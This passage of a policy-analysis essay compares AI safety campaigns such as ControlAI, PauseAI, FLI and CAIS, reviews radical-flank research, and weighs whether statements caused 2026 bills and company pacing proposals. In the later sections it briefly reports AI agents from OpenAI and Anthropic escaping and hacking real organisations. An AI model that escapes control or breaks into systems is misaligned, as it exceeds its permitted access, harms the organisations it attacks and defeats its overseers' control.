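lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and placed it at or near the top for speed. The rates below, worked out from their figures, cover ControlAI and the three closest comparisons. The People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, Zero Hour for a climate and nature bill, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask for a climate law.

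| Campaign | Parliamentary supporters | Period | Supporters per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, of whom 93 at Westminster | 16 months | 7.8 (5.8 at Westminster) |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

ControlAI leads the People's Pledge only when the devolved legislatures are counted, and it recruited only about three MPs a month. But the People's Pledge began with a sympathetic press and 61% public support for a referendum, and the Big Ask had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament. ControlAI had three people and was raising a subject that most politicians had never considered. Its performance was impressive for a team of that size, though it was not the fastest.

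PauseAI's leaders doubt that briefings are enough. They describe a politician who finds a briefing convincing and then does nothing because no voter has mentioned the subject. Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the European Parliament, told them in February that she agreed with them but needed more public support. They think a campaign's main job is to make it politically safe to act on such briefings.

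ControlAI's results partly contradict this. lgonza credits the 10,000 emails from the public with only five to ten of the signatures, though most of the emails came after much of the recruiting. ControlAI tells visitors to its website that politicians support it partly because of thousands of such messages. Briefings clearly can produce signatures without much public pressure. But Bricmont was talking about action, and signing a mild statement is less risky for a politician than voting against the party leadership, so PauseAI may still be right about what it takes to pass a law.

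Companies have far better access to ministers than any of these groups. lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is slightly unfair because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, but a campaign with a hundred friendly backbenchers still has little direct contact with the people who decide which bills the government introduces.

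### Radical and moderate groups

Campaigners often argue that a radical group helps the moderate ones. If protesters demand a complete halt, a politician can agree to safety tests and appear reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. The opposite argument is that the radicals' behaviour discredits everyone who shares their concern, because the public and politicians don't distinguish between the groups.

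PauseAI's leaders accept some of both arguments. They use the activist Bill Moyer's theory that a movement needs four roles: citizens, reformers inside institutions, rebels, and "change agents" who organise the public. They see PauseAI as a change agent and groups like ControlAI as reformers. They think rebels are needed too, but that PauseAI would lose its credibility if people mistook it for a rebel group. So they won't ally with groups they expect to encourage violence, and they are wary of the wider anti-AI movement.

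The best experimental evidence favours the first argument, within limits. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, and the researchers varied how radical the second group was. People supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property. The contrast made the moderates seem less radical, although their description had not changed.

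A radical agenda did not have this effect by itself. This matters for AI because PauseAI, FLI and CAIS all use lawful methods, and nearly all of their disagreement is about what to demand. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that a call to prohibit superintelligence makes a call for preparation more acceptable. Violence or vandalism might do so, but would probably lose the movement a lot of support. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking highways, reduced support for the movement behind them.

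Evidence from a real protest is consistent with the 2022 experiments. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same British people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that had missed the news, so the researchers could not be sure that the protest was the reason. The result also may not apply to AI safety groups, because Friends of the Earth was already familiar and few people would confuse it with Just Stop Oil, whereas most voters couldn't name one AI safety group, let alone tell two apart.

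Zvi Mowshowitz believes this kind of confusion happened in 2023. He claims that opponents used FLI's pause letter to mock anyone worried about AI, and that the letter also weakened the impact of the CAIS statement, which he much preferred. There was similar confusion about FLI's 2025 statement. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, although it covered only superintelligence.

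He may be right, but he offers no measurement, and some of the evidence counts against him. The heads of the three leading laboratories signed the CAIS statement only two months after the pause letter, so the letter didn't deter them from signing. They might even have welcomed a milder way to express concern. British politicians were still signing a statement based on the CAIS wording three years later. None of this shows how much more influence CAIS would have had without the pause letter. A researcher could study part of the question cheaply by showing the CAIS statement to two groups, after telling only one of them about the pause letter. The experiments on radical flanks don't settle it, because participants learned that the groups were separate, whereas political opponents have an incentive to blur the difference.

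### What has followed from letters and campaigns

The pause letter failed to bring about a pause in 2023, and the leading companies went on to train much more powerful models. FLI's call for a prohibition hasn't produced one either.

ControlAI can show a more direct influence on legislation. It brought about two proposals, though neither has changed the law. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Sobel also introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, that would make developing superintelligence a crime. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills that individual MPs introduce without the government's backing very rarely become law.

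American campaigners against data centres have done better. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that in the November 2026 midterm elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. Residents had a local grievance and could vote on it directly. People who worry about superintelligence have neither advantage, although Giella also cites a poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

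Of the political events around the time employees released *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act is the easiest to rule out as a result of the statement. Ted Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July, five days before the statement. Its sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, want developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order a shutdown. The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is time-stamped 13 July, so the bill did not originate with OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July of its agents' break-in either. The disclosure probably helped the bill get attention, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) covered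 the two together.

The older CAIS statement has a slightly better claim to having caused the bill. Lieu signed it in 2023, and lgonza describes him as the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began. But he most likely signed because he was already worried, so his signature is better evidence that the bill grew out of his existing concern than that the statement caused it.

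Representative Josh Gottheimer's endorsement on 4 August is the one event that *Pacing the Frontier* plainly caused. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), published by his office, names the statement and mentions its more than 1,300 signatories. But he began with models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped and hacked real organisations, and said these incidents made the need for "clear, mandatory rules" obvious. His later bill with the Republican Mike Lawler was much weaker. Common Dreams reports that it would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely. The statement's request for an international pacing effort is hard to find in the bill.

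On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had written safety rules. The bill is close to what FLI and PauseAI had been demanding, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, justifies it by the summer's incidents and the companies' broken promises, and mentions no letter or campaign. Sanders did speak at a conference called the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), but that was after he had announced the bill. Years of statements and protests may have made a ban easier to propose, but the public record establishes only that they came before it.

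Five state legislators who had sponsored laws on frontier AI safety published their own appeal the same day. Two were from New York, including Assemblymember Alex Bores, two from Illinois and one from California. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* asked the laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. The legislators wrote of initiatives to "pace the frontier", almost certainly echoing the title of the employees' July statement, which may also have given them some confidence that people inside the companies would agree. But they cited AI agents' misbehaviour as their reason and did not mention the employees. They also wanted companies to act immediately, while the employees had asked the federal government to prepare.

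The companies' own proposals came later still. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the idea of using it came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

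Pachocki had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Kaplan used its phrase in his title, so these proposals clearly continue the same discussion. It is much less clear that the statement caused them. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, and OpenAI had helped with the statement's wording. Axios quotes Altman saying on a podcast that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities. The statement therefore came partly from views the companies already held.

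The statement could still have helped by creating common knowledge. Before July, a company that proposed limits might have feared that its rivals would ignore them. Afterwards, each company could see that senior people at its rivals had publicly asked for a way to slow down. But OpenAI made its proposal four months later, and by then the leading chief executives had also publicly backed pacing, which would have reassured competitors more than their employees' signatures did.
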